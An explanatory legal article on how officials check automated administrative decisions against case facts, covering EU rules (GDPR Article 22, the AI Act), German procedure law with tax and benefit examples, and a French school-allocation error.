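# Human review of automated administrative decisions against the facts of the case

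## The duty to decide on the facts and the place of a human check

In human review of an automated administrative decision, an official checks an algorithm's result about a particular person against the facts of that person's case. Public authorities use algorithms to calculate taxes, grant or stop benefits, allocate university places, sort visa applications and select claims for fraud checks. The term "algorithm" covers far more than artificial intelligence. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, France's public ombudsman, includes even a spreadsheet that works out entitlement to a benefit from fixed criteria. A decision is automated when its content comes from the algorithm alone, whereas the algorithm provides decision support when an official decides and uses its result as one element among others.

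A hypothetical case shows the purpose of checking a decision against the facts. A woman receives 600 euros a month in unemployment assistance. The law lets the authority cut the payment by 30 per cent for one month if she misses an appointment at the job centre without good reason. A program reads the attendance list and a field in which staff enter excuses, and it orders the cut if she was absent and the field is empty. On the morning of her appointment, an ambulance takes the woman to hospital with appendicitis. She phones nobody, so the field stays empty, and the next month she receives 420 euros. The decision is wrong even though the attendance list is accurate, the arithmetic is right and the program followed its specification. She had a good reason for missing the appointment, but no step in the procedure brought it to the authority's attention.

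### Duties older than the computer

The authority in this case has broken rules that applied to paper files long before automation. The details vary by country, but four duties recur: to investigate, to weigh the relevant circumstances, to hear the person and to give reasons.

The duty to investigate requires an authority to establish the facts on which its decision depends. In the Tameside case of 1976, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. An official who receives a machine's result has to find out which facts it rests on and whether the legal rule depends on any others. In the present case, the rule depends on the reason for an absence, which an empty field doesn't show but one phone call would have established. No authority can pursue every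 possibility in every file, and how far it must go depends on what is at stake and whether something in the file gives it reason to inquire further.

Once the facts are established, the official must consider every circumstance that the law makes relevant. A score or a proposed amount cannot replace this step, because it reflects only the factors that the system's designers chose. To weigh the circumstances, the official needs to know which factors the system used. The official also needs the authority to reach a different result, since even a careful reading of the file cannot change the outcome without it.

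The right to a hearing supplies facts that no database holds. In Goss v. Lopez, the US Supreme Court applied it even to school suspensions of up to ten days, requiring notice of the charges and, if the pupil denied them, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give his side of the story. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), pairs this case with Morgan v. United States, which held that the one who hears must be the one who decides. An official who receives a machine's result must therefore tell the person what data it rests on, early enough for the person's reply to affect the decision, and must be able to act on that reply. A clerk who types the person's statement into a form and waits for a new result does not obviously meet that standard. However, it is unsettled whether a human being must do the hearing, and Pasquale could find no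 court of last resort that had decided the question.

The reasons for a decision connect the facts to the rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own institutions to give reasons, and national laws put similar duties on national authorities. "The system calculated a reduction" is not a reason, because it only identifies where the result came from. In the hospital case, an official who had to give reasons would have had to explain why the woman had no good reason, and could not have done so. The duty to give reasons is therefore a check on the decision as well as a service to the person who receives it.

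Pasquale argues that due process in all but the most trivial or routine cases must include a human judgment, along with the chance to explain one's case, an explanation of the judgment and an appeal. He draws partly on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that whoever judges others should be open to judgment under the same process, and that this reciprocity has value even if it makes decisions no more correct. There are also practical arguments for automation. The Defender of Rights, though not enthusiastic about algorithms, grants that they can force an authority to spell out criteria it used to apply obscurely, and that human officials are not always neutral and sometimes discriminate. But clear criteria and equal treatment do not help the woman in hospital, because her case depends on a fact the criteria do not cover. The older duties are enough in her case, whether or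 not one accepts the argument from reciprocity.

### Four ways for a result to be wrong

Her case is an example of an ignored fact, which is one that matters in law but that the system did not collect, could not represent or gave no weight. Algorithms also make other kinds of errors, and those errors have different remedies.

A wrong input is a false entry. For example, if a clerk marks the wrong person as absent, the program may cut the benefit of a man who arrived on time. The code and the legal rule are both correct in this case, so correcting the entry also corrects the decision.

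A wrongly coded rule departs from the law in every case it applies to. If the law limits the cut to one month and the program repeats it until somebody intervenes, everyone with an absence loses too much. Pasquale recalls that the law professor Danielle Citron warned in 2008 about American states that decided benefit claims with code that oversimplified the legislation. Michigan's MIDAS system charged people with having received benefits they were not owed. It billed more than 40,000 of them for about five times the original benefits, and 93 per cent of the charges later turned out to be wrong. Those figures include wrong charges of every kind, so they are little evidence of how many came from the code.

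The last failure occurs when a rule suits most people but gives the wrong result for someone unusual. When the pandemic prevented school examinations in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual graded pupils with an algorithm that drew on their schools' past results. The lawyers Joe Tomlinson and Jack Maxwell warned beforehand that a high achiever in a historically weak school might get a lower grade than she deserved, and that past results might be a poor guide for small schools whose grades vary from year to year. The government then gave way and changed the method, as Paul Daly recounts in his August 2020 post *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*. Even if the school's record was accurate and the formula ran as designed, a gifted pupil could get too low a grade because earlier pupils had done badly.

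Some cases fit more than one of these categories. The program in the hospital case was arguably badly coded, because it treated an empty field as proof that no reason existed. A better program would have stopped and passed the case to a person, which is known as referral to an official. Someone would still have had to ask for the reason, because the program could not have supplied it.

What an official can discover by reading, and what takes a question to somebody else, differs for each failure:

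| Failure | Visible from the file | Needs inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | An impossible value, or a document that contradicts the entry | A plausible but false value |
| Ignored fact | A document in the file that the program did not use | Anything that nobody asked for or sent in |
| Rule wrongly coded | A result that differs from a calculation by hand under the law | The fault in the code and the other cases it affected |
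| Typical rule, atypical case | Signs that the person differs from the group behind the rule | Whether the difference matters, and what result would fit |

Of these errors, an ignored fact is the one an official can least reliably find by reading the file. A competent official will see the mistake in a minute if the hospital sent a discharge letter and somebody scanned it, but if no letter arrived, the file looks regular even though the decision is just as wrong. An authority that tells its staff to "check the file" is therefore asking them to look for only some of the errors.

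### What "manifest error" can mean

Lawyers and administrators often call the visible kind a manifest error, but they use the phrase for three different things.

In everyday use, an error is manifest if a competent official would see it from the file without further inquiry. Failing to read the discharge letter is an example. This meaning matters most for human review because it describes what an authority can fairly expect a reviewer to notice with the documents and a few minutes.

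A narrower meaning covers clerical slips. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, lets an authority correct typing errors, arithmetic errors and similar obvious inaccuracies in a decision at any time. Typically, the authority wrote down something other than what it decided, as when a letter gives a payment of 4,200 euros but the calculation comes to 420. The authority cannot use this power to change a decision that it intended but based on a mistaken view of the facts. The cut in the hospital case is therefore not a clerical slip, even with the discharge letter in the file, and the authority would have to withdraw or change the decision under other rules.

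Courts use the third meaning. Where a law leaves an authority a wide margin of assessment, EU courts and French administrative courts do not replace the official's view with their own. They check whether the official got the facts right, and beyond that they intervene only against a manifest error of assessment, meaning a conclusion that no defensible reading of the evidence supports. Such an error need not be obvious from the file, since establishing it can take months of expert argument. If a court finds no manifest error, it has held only that the result stayed within the margin, so the judgment does not prove that the result was correct or that the authority's algorithm works.

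### Three points at which a person can check

An official can look at the case before the decision takes effect, after the person complains, or later still, as part of a sample.

Only a check before the decision can spare the person the loss altogether, but the algorithm's result may already influence how the official sees the case. Until the summer of 2020, the British immigration authorities used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on red applications. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, against 48.59 per cent of red ones. That gap does not prove bias, because the red applications may have been weaker. But the tool rated some nationalities as risky partly because of earlier refusals, and the refusals that resulted from extra scrutiny went back into its data. Daly, who reports the lawyer Rafe Jennings's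 account of the tool, describes officers as affected by confirmation bias. Officers also had to justify approving a red application to a more senior officer, so they put their effort mainly into finding grounds for refusal.

Daly describes a different system in Canada for some temporary visas. Its algorithm automatically approves straightforward applications on eligibility, and officers handle the rest as usual. The labels indicate how complicated a file is, not whether it is likely to succeed, so they give officers no obvious cue to refuse. If an authority has people to check only some of its cases before deciding, this looks like the better way to use them, because an official considers the case of anyone who stands to lose, and the automatic route can lead only to approval on eligibility.

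Human checks before a decision can cause delays. Some British councils used algorithms to flag benefit claims as high-risk for fraud, and staff then double-checked the flagged claims, which could delay payment without the claimant's knowledge. About 20 councils had stopped using such tools by the time Daly wrote. One of them had found that its system often marked low-risk claims as high-risk. Daly also offers the opposite reading, that the algorithm quickly cleared many claimants who would otherwise have waited for an officer.

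An appeal lets the person concerned supply facts that the file may lack. In an internal appeal, the authority or a body attached to it reconsiders the decision before any court does. Daly thinks the pupils of 2020 most needed a person or panel who could look at the circumstances behind an aberrant grade and replace it where appropriate. He thinks judicial review would have helped them little, because a court could at best have declared the grades unlawful and was very unlikely to order a university to admit anyone. What appeal bodies may re-examine varies a good deal from one system to another, but all of them depend on somebody complaining. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms, partly, it says, because people see the outcome of a decision and not the process that led to it. The woman with appendicitis, for example, might well assume that the authority had considered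 her hospital stay and found it insufficient.

An authority can check decisions without waiting for complaints by drawing finished cases at random and having officials decide them again from the facts. This comes too late to prevent harm in the sampled cases, but it can reveal a coding fault that no individual would recognise, and it lets the authority estimate how often the whole procedure goes wrong. To find ignored facts, the reviewers have to contact some of the people concerned. If they only reread the files, they will repeat mistakes that look correct on file.

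### The European rules on automated decisions

European Union law adds its own rules to these national duties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies whether a fixed formula or a machine-learning system makes the decision, for example to stop a benefit.

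The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined the method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse took no action, so she went to court, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

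The Court required a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and the calculation was plainly automatic. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a low score. The Court held that where a third party "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it has already taken an automated decision. A narrower reading would have left a gap, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank that made the decision generally did not know how the score had been calculated.

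The judgment is a warning to public authorities that if their officials follow a score in nearly every case, the score may count as the decision even though an official signs the letter. It is less certain how far this applies. The case involved three parties, a scoring agency, a bank and a customer, and the Court looked at the score without examining what the bank's employees did with it. If one authority both produced the score and acted on it, the argument would depend more directly on whether the official had a real part in the decision. The Defender of Rights notes that French court rulings and research raise this doubt about decisions that authorities describe as only "partially automated".

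The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. Public authorities will mostly rely on the last exception. The article expressly guarantees human intervention only for the first two and requires "suitable measures" for the third. The Court largely removed this difference by holding that a law authorising automation must provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision, along with measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. An authority can therefore comply without involving an official at the outset, provided that a person is available to intervene afterwards. In the hospital case, unless national law required more,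 the person would have to live on 420 euros for a month before a phone call with an official.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations that opposes the change, reads the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the amendment. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported. The existing article remains in force in the meantime.

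### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop them or have them developed, to design and build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, as reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to halt the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

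Officials need the power to override in order to carry out the older duties. But nothing in this list obliges anyone to compare an output with the facts of an individual case, or to look for a fact that the system never received. An overseer could understand the program in the hospital case perfectly, interpret its output correctly and still leave the cut in place. The warning about bias also has a weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that because the Act concentrates on providers, it does not deal adequately with the design and working context that cause the bias.

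Many of the systems that cut benefits may also fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A program that merely executes rules written by people does not ordinarily do that. Some rule-based systems may still qualify, since the Act's classification of AI technologies now includes expert and knowledge-based systems. The attendance program, however, would probably fall outside Article 14 and remain subject to Article 22.

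An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also postponed the high-risk duties from their general starting date of 2 August 2026. The stated reasons are late technical standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national supervisors. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, migration and access to essential public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I.

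A system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and public authorities must in any case bring systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030. Under the regulation's preamble, this grace period applies to a type and model as a whole, so an agency could install a new copy of an older system in 2029, with its design unchanged, and still have until August 2030 to comply with Article 14. Throughout that period, national law still requires its officials to establish the facts of each case.

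## The German rule on facts that the automatic procedure does not collect

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) has long required authorities to investigate the facts of each case on their own initiative. A third sentence, added to section 24(1) in 2017, applies to authorities that use automatic systems to issue administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as tax assessments or permit refusals. These authorities must take into account factual statements by the party that are significant for the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not establish.

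If the woman with appendicitis had written to a German job centre about her hospital stay, the authority would have had to consider her letter, even if its program had no field for illness. The rule covers only facts, so a complaint that the 30 per cent cut is too harsh would not trigger it. It applies whether a machine handles the whole procedure or an official establishes the facts and a program then applies the law to them. The legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, regard the rule as a clarification, because the duty to investigate already applied to automated procedures. Another lawyer, Stegmüller, has questioned whether Germany needed it. Its practical value is probably in system design, because an authority that must consider unexpected facts needs a way to take a case out of the automatic procedure.

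### From tax law to the rest of the administration

The rule came out of a tax reform. In December 2015 the Federal Government proposed a bill that would let tax offices issue assessments without an official. In May 2016 the finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, recommended matching provisions for general and social administration, and all of them took effect on 1 January 2017. The stated aims were faster procedures and lower costs.

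The reform also settled an argument that went back to the 1950s. Sceptics held that a machine could not produce an administrative act, because such an act required human will. Their opponents replied that officials exercise that will when they decide to automate the procedure. Ludwigs and Velling find this reply convincing and cite a 2021 decision of the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia that reached the same conclusion. The reply establishes only that the authority is responsible for the decision, not that anybody has looked at the facts of the case.

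For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code (SGB X) repeats word for word the duty to consider the party's statements. This provision would govern the job centre. Tax law achieves a similar result through a field in the tax return.

### Which decisions a machine may make alone

Section 35a VwVfG (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic systems if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose what to do, typically by using the word "may". It has a margin of assessment if the courts give only limited review to its judgment of whether a legal condition is met, as with exam marking. The finance committee reasoned that both require a human to judge the individual case.

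The permission has to come from a law or regulation, so an authority cannot grant it to itself by internal instruction. For example, the treaty between the German states on the broadcasting fee allows the regional broadcasters to issue fee notices fully automatically under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, again provided that there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Standard vehicle registration for private individuals may also be fully automated.

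Legislators can also change a decision so that it meets the second condition. In May 2024 the Transport Ministry sent a draft regulation on drones to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, which published it as *Verordnung zur Einführung automatisierter Verwaltungsakte im Anwendungsbereich der Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2024). The Federal Aviation Office could charge companies and other legal persons between 20 and 50 euros to register as drone operators. Because the office had to choose an amount within that range, it could not automate the fee notices. The draft replaced the range with a fixed fee of 50 euros, which the office had always charged legal persons. Nobody would pay more, but officials could no longer charge a small club 30 euros, even if they had a good reason.

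Tax and social law are more permissive and require no further legal provision. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a SGB X allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The law professor Guckelberger (2024) writes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that authorities therefore have discretion over whether to automate.

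| | General administration | Social administration | Tax administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation allowed if | A legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | There is no reason for an official to handle the case | There is no reason for an official to handle the case |
| Duty to consider further facts | Section 24(1), third sentence, VwVfG | Section 31a, second sentence, SGB X | Sections 150(7) and 155(4) of the Fiscal Code |
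| Place to state them that the provision guarantees | None | None | A section or data field in the tax return |

Scholars disagree about whether authorities may fully automate decisions that depend on vague legal terms. Whether somebody had a "good reason" for missing an appointment normally involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, because a court can review the answer in full. The wording of section 35a would therefore not stop an authority from automating the question. Several commentators want to bar automation here as well, because a vague term is just as hard for a program to apply whether or not courts review the result in full. Ludwigs and Velling object that neither the wording nor the history of section 35a supports this. They see less of a problem in social and tax law, where a difficult term is itself a reason to involve an official. The finance committee took the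 same view of section 31a, and that view would be a strong argument against the attendance program.

Commentators also disagree about cases where the authority formally has discretion but only one result would be lawful. Most of those whom Ludwigs and Velling cite would allow automation here, though some of them limit this to cases where the single result follows from general guidelines. If it follows from one person's particular circumstances, a program would have to recognise those circumstances, a task the law assigned to an official. Parliament can also set the second condition aside for a particular field, because a specific statute takes precedence over the general Act.

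### How the two provisions fit together

Section 35a concerns types of decision, and an authority can determine whether a type qualifies before it processes any cases. Section 24 concerns the individual case. Both are needed because a decision that involves no discretion can still depend on a fact the program does not account for. For example, a registration fee may be fixed at 50 euros, but an operator who has already paid it owes nothing more.

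According to the finance committee's report, when a party makes a relevant statement, the system takes the case out of the automatic procedure for an official to examine. If the statement changes only an address or a date, the case can return to the automatic procedure, and the decision still counts as fully automated. If it changes the result, an official has to finish the case. A program can also refer whole categories of cases to an official. Ludwigs and Velling mention that in practice authorities do this when they are about to refuse an application.

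Ludwigs and Velling also argue that section 24 makes vague terms less of a problem, because it will usually prevent full automation of a complex case anyway. This is true once the relevant facts have reached the authority. If nobody mentions them, a complex case looks like a simple one and the machine completes it.

### One tax return from filing to correction

A hypothetical nurse earned 42,000 euros last year, including a 3,000-euro bonus that her contract required her to repay when she resigned in October. Her taxable wages are therefore 39,000 euros, but her former employer has already reported 42,000 to the tax office electronically.

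Under section 150(7) of the Fiscal Code, data that employers and similar bodies transmit count as the taxpayer's own statements unless she enters something different in the part of the return provided for that purpose. If she does nothing, the law treats the 42,000 euros as her figure. The same provision requires the tax office to give her a section or data field for anything she thinks an official should handle. She uses it to explain the repayment.

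Her entry triggers a referral because section 155(4) makes information in this field a reason for an official to handle the case. She does not have to convince anybody beforehand that the point matters, since her own view is enough under the law. The official reads the explanation, asks for a bank statement and assesses her on 39,000 euros. The referral covers only what she wrote, so the official may well leave the rest of the return to automatic processing.

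Without that entry, her case would depend on the risk filters. Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use automatic systems to judge which returns need further inquiry, and to take cost into account. At a minimum, officials must examine whatever the system flags and be able to select cases themselves. The system must pick a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full, though the section sets no percentage. The administration must regularly check whether the system meets its aims. The tax authorities may not publish details of the filters if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so outsiders can hardly judge how well the filters work.

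The filters would probably not help the nurse, because they find errors that leave a trace in the data, and the repayment left none. Her return and her employer's report both give 42,000 euros, so a program that compares them finds no discrepancy. Random selection at least gives her return a chance of a full examination even if the filters don't flag it. But an official who examined it would see nothing irregular unless something prompted a question about the bonus.

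Once the assessment arrives, she has one month to object. After that, she needs a specific ground for correction:

- Section 129 lets the tax office correct its own clerical slips in the assessment.
- Section 173a covers typing and arithmetic errors that the taxpayer made in preparing the return.
- Section 175b requires a correction if data from an employer or similar body were wrong to the taxpayer's disadvantage.
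- Section 173 allows for facts that come to light later and lower the tax, but normally only if the taxpayer was not grossly at fault for the delay.

None of the first three clearly fits, because nobody mistyped anything and the employer correctly reported what it had paid. The nurse would have to rely on section 173 and explain why she left the field empty. If her employer had instead reported 45,000 euros by mistake, section 175b would help her even though she had overlooked the error.

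A judgment of the Federal Fiscal Court from 2020 (VIII R 4/17) shows how narrow the power to correct obvious errors is. A taxpayer had correctly declared more than 100,000 euros from self-employment, but the tax office missed the relevant form when it scanned his return. The risk system flagged the case for an official. She worked through the warnings without checking whether the office had recorded this income, and the assessment left it out. When the office noticed a year later, it tried to correct the assessment under section 129. The court refused because the official had reason to investigate and failed to do so, which is more than a mechanical slip. The taxpayer gained, but the error had remained after both automated screening and human review, even though the correct figure was in the return.

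### What the rule depends on

The third sentence of section 24(1) applies only to facts that the party has stated. The woman in hospital stated none, so it would not have helped her, and she would have had to rely on the general duty to investigate. People who are ill, who read German poorly or who do not know which facts matter are the least likely to tell an authority about those facts, and they often have the most unusual circumstances.

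Only the tax provisions guarantee a field on the form where a person can make a statement. Section 24 and section 31a SGB X oblige the authority to consider a statement but do not require it to provide a text box, a telephone number or an invitation to write. If an online form has only drop-down menus, the authority may therefore receive no statement to consider. An authority that designed its form this way could hardly claim to have met its general duty to investigate, but an applicant would need to know what was missing from the form to complain about it.

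Someone at the authority also has to read the statement. Section 155(4) refers to handling by officials, whereas section 24 requires "the authority" to take the statement into account without specifying how. The finance committee clearly had a person in mind. Still, an authority could file a letter in the electronic record while the program continues without it, and the decision would look the same to the recipient. The safest design stops the automatic procedure as soon as any free text or letter arrives, until an official has recorded what the statement means for the case. This takes time, because many entries will be irrelevant, but a program that discards them on its own makes the judgment that the referral was meant to give to a person.

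The drone draft goes further than section 24. Besides repeating the duty to consider statements, it gives drone pilots who apply for a certificate of competence the right to present their point of view and the right to a decision by an official. Once a pilot invokes either right, even without offering a new fact, the Federal Aviation Office may no longer decide automatically. The ministry explained that the provision is meant to meet the requirements of Article 22 GDPR. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 required a right to challenge the decision. The draft does not mention this right, but German law provides it through objections and court actions.

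### Whether the authority may drop the hearing

Section 28 VwVfG normally entitles people to a hearing before an authority interferes with their rights. Since 1976 it has allowed the authority to skip the hearing when it issues an act "with the help of" automatic systems. Parliament was thinking of mainframe computers that calculated a result from facts an official had entered. Scholars dispute whether the exception also covers procedures without any official. Guckelberger, Harbou and Stelkens think that full automation is a form of automation and so falls under the old special rules. Braun Binder disagrees. Ludwigs and Velling side with the first group because, they argue, a fully automated act is also issued with the help of a machine, just to a greater degree.

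Even then, the authority must justify dropping the hearing when it exercises its discretion. Defenders of the exception originally justified it mainly by the limited storage of computers at the time, and Ludwigs and Velling accept that nobody can seriously argue this today. They still do not regard every omission of a hearing as unlawful. Following Stelkens, they argue that section 24(1), third sentence, addresses the concern because it requires the authority to consider individual facts that the machine would miss.

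This argument is convincing for a tax return, where a hearing would add little because the taxpayer writes to the authority before it decides and has a field for anything unusual. It is weak when the authority acts on its own initiative. A hearing tells people what the authority intends to do and which facts it relies on, so they know what to contradict. Section 24 protects only statements that people make without this information. Someone who does not know that a program has marked her as absent has no reason to send in a hospital letter.

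Social law preserves more of the right to a hearing. Section 24 of SGB X has no exception specifically for automatic systems, though it has one for large numbers of similar decisions. A job centre could try to rely on that exception, but cuts for missed appointments differ in the reason for the absence, which is the one respect that matters. If the hospital case arose in Germany, a letter asking the woman why she had missed her appointment would protect her better than the rule on ignored facts.

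People who receive a wrong decision can often file an objection, Germany's main form of internal appeal. In general administrative law, the authority then re-examines whether the decision was lawful and whether it was sensible. Martini and Nink, whom Ludwigs and Velling cite, argue that section 35a rules out automating the review of whether it was sensible.

### Differences between the states and pending changes

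Much of German administration falls under the procedure acts of the sixteen states. In 2023, Ludwigs and Velling counted seven states that had copied the federal section 35a and six that applied it by reference. A bill in the parliament of Baden-Württemberg, one of the seven, also added the federal sentence on ignored facts to the state's own section 24. Bremen and Thuringia had no rule on full automation, and Ludwigs and Velling conclude that authorities there probably may not use it unless a more specific law permits it.

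Bavaria's provision on investigation, Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 24 Untersuchungsgrundsatz*, lacks the third sentence of the federal provision. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not expressly limit full automation to decisions without discretion. It instead requires regular checks of whether the automatic systems are suitable, objective and economical. Bavarian authorities must still consider every circumstance that matters to the individual case, including those in the person's favour. If the federal sentence merely clarifies an existing duty, a Bavarian who reports a hospital stay is in the same legal position as anyone else in Germany, although she cannot cite a provision that expressly applies this duty to automated decisions.

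The federal Act may soon change. In a progress report of June 2026, the Federal Government (Bundesregierung, 2026) planned to put a bill to develop the VwVfG further before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year, after consulting the states. In tax law, a draft of the annual tax bill dated 19 May 2026, which Table.Briefings (2026) made available, listed the use of AI by tax authorities among its main points. The corresponding list in the government's August version, printed by the Bundesrat (2026), no longer mentions it. Language models could help tax offices sort the explanations that taxpayers write in the free-text field. As long as section 155(4) treats such an explanation as a reason for an official to handle the case, a model could help the official read it but not replace the official.

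## The French pupil whose school marks were recorded as zero

The nurse's German tax file did not show that she had repaid the bonus, so even a careful official could have missed it. In France in 2021, a pupil did not get a place at any of the schools she had chosen because of an error that was plainly visible in her file. The Defender of Rights investigated the case and describes it in the 2024 report on public algorithms.

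### How Affelnet allocates school places

At about 15, French pupils move from lower secondary school to a lycée. Families enter their choices of school on Affelnet, a national platform that handles hundreds of thousands of pupils a year. Each regional education authority then allocates places with an algorithm that turns a pupil's file into points. According to the Académie de Martinique, the island's education authority, families there can list up to ten choices. The points for each choice reflect marks in individual subjects and mastery of a national set of core skills, and some applicants receive a bonus. The Académie de Paris, which places nearly 17,000 pupils a year, says the software assigns places by the order of a family's choices and the pupil's points.

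In a hypothetical case, a lycée has 100 places and 150 applicants, whose marks earn them between 500 and 900 points each. Some also receive a 100-point bonus. A girl with 850 points for her marks can expect a place. If her marks are entered as zero, she has at most 100 points and comes last. The same happens at every other lycée on her list, including her safe option, because they all use the same marks.

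Officially, the algorithm only supports decisions. Under a 2017 ministerial order, its purpose is to facilitate the allocation of places. The Education Code makes the regional director of education responsible for assigning them, with the help of a committee.

### A value of 0.000

At the end of the first round in 2021, the girl in the real case had been refused every choice. Her parents were astonished, given her marks, and asked to see the information behind the decision. The sheet listing her points showed 0.000 for school assessments. The Defender calls this a gross administrative error, and it was discovered and corrected only because her parents had asked.

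Losing every choice is serious for a pupil of that age. In *Lycéens sans affectation scolaire*, the member of parliament Saintoul (2023) wrote that nearly 13,500 secondary pupils still had no lycée place on 15 September 2023, about two weeks into the school year. His figure covers pupils without a place for any reason, so it does not measure how often files contain errors.

The Defender inferred from the zero that no committee had looked at the file. A pupil with no points for her schoolwork is so unusual that anyone who read the sheet would have asked why, and nobody had. The Defender therefore presumed that the software alone had decided, and raised the matter with the education authority. The authority supplied no information about any involvement of the committee or any opinion its members had given, which the Defender took as confirmation.

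The authority answered that a mark of 0.000 could mean the pupil had been exempt from assessment or absent. The Defender replied that such cases were rare, so the authority should have checked the reason before it decided.

The inference is uncertain, since the committee could have gone through a long list and overlooked one line. But the authority would have held any minutes, and it produced none. A member who saw the zero and passed over it would not have exercised much judgment either. The authority's answer also points to a design fault. If 0.000 can mean that a pupil has no marks, the system uses the same figure for missing information and for the worst possible performance. The program in the hospital case had a similar fault, since it treated an empty field as proof that the woman had no excuse.

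Schools check their entries, but may do so too early to catch this kind of error. In a calendar of the Académie de Versailles, apparently for 2023, schools begin checking entries on 31 May, and the transfer of pupils' electronic school records into Affelnet begins on 2 June. A check on 31 May could not have caught a mark that went missing in the transfer.

The Defender warns against treating the case as isolated and suspects that decisions may be automated on a massive scale, at least for some pupils. One complaint cannot establish how many files contain a false zero, but it is better evidence about the procedure, because if nobody examined a file with such a striking value, there is little reason to think anybody examined the ordinary ones. The Versailles calendar also lists committees for particular groups, such as young people returning to education, so officials quite possibly study some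 files closely while the software decides the rest.

### From a ban to four safeguards

Some of the legal rules depend on whether a person looked at the file. France's Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978 prohibited authorities from fully automating individual decisions. In a report to the Senate the year before, Jacques Thyraud had warned against automating decisions that often required nuance and even delicacy. When a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the Act still forbids the court to base it on an automated evaluation of that person's personality.

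For administrative decisions, the government sought more freedom in 2018. Its impact study argued that people's rights do not always depend on human intervention and gave the calculation of income tax as an example. It also argued that an outright ban held back authorities that make very large numbers of decisions under precise rules. Parliament kept the prohibition as a principle but allowed fully automated administrative decisions on four conditions:

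1. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and provide the main elements needed to understand it. A decision without this notice is invalid.
2. The public body that uses the algorithm must keep control of the processing.
3. The person must be able to obtain human intervention on appeal. An authority may not decide an internal appeal by automated means alone.
4. The decision must not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religious belief.

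The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, approved the change in June 2018 and clarified that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without oversight and validation by the authority responsible for it. This restriction excludes machine-learning systems that keep changing their rules unsupervised and does not affect a fixed points scale such as Affelnet's.

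These conditions are looser than the German ones because they do not exclude decisions that involve discretion, and they do not require the authority to consider unexpected facts before it decides. French law relies instead on notice and appeal. If an official looks at a pupil's file only on appeal, that may be too late for a pupil who needs a school by September.

Some of this protection extends to partially automated decisions, which an official makes with an algorithm's help. The authority must still generally inform people about the algorithm, and a person must take part in deciding any internal appeal. But the ban on using sensitive data and some of the GDPR's duties to explain apply only to fully automated decisions, so an authority has an incentive to say that an official took part. In their 2021 guidance on university admissions, the education ministries concluded that universities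 did not have to give applicants the information about the algorithm's logic that the GDPR would otherwise require, because the decisions were not fully automated.

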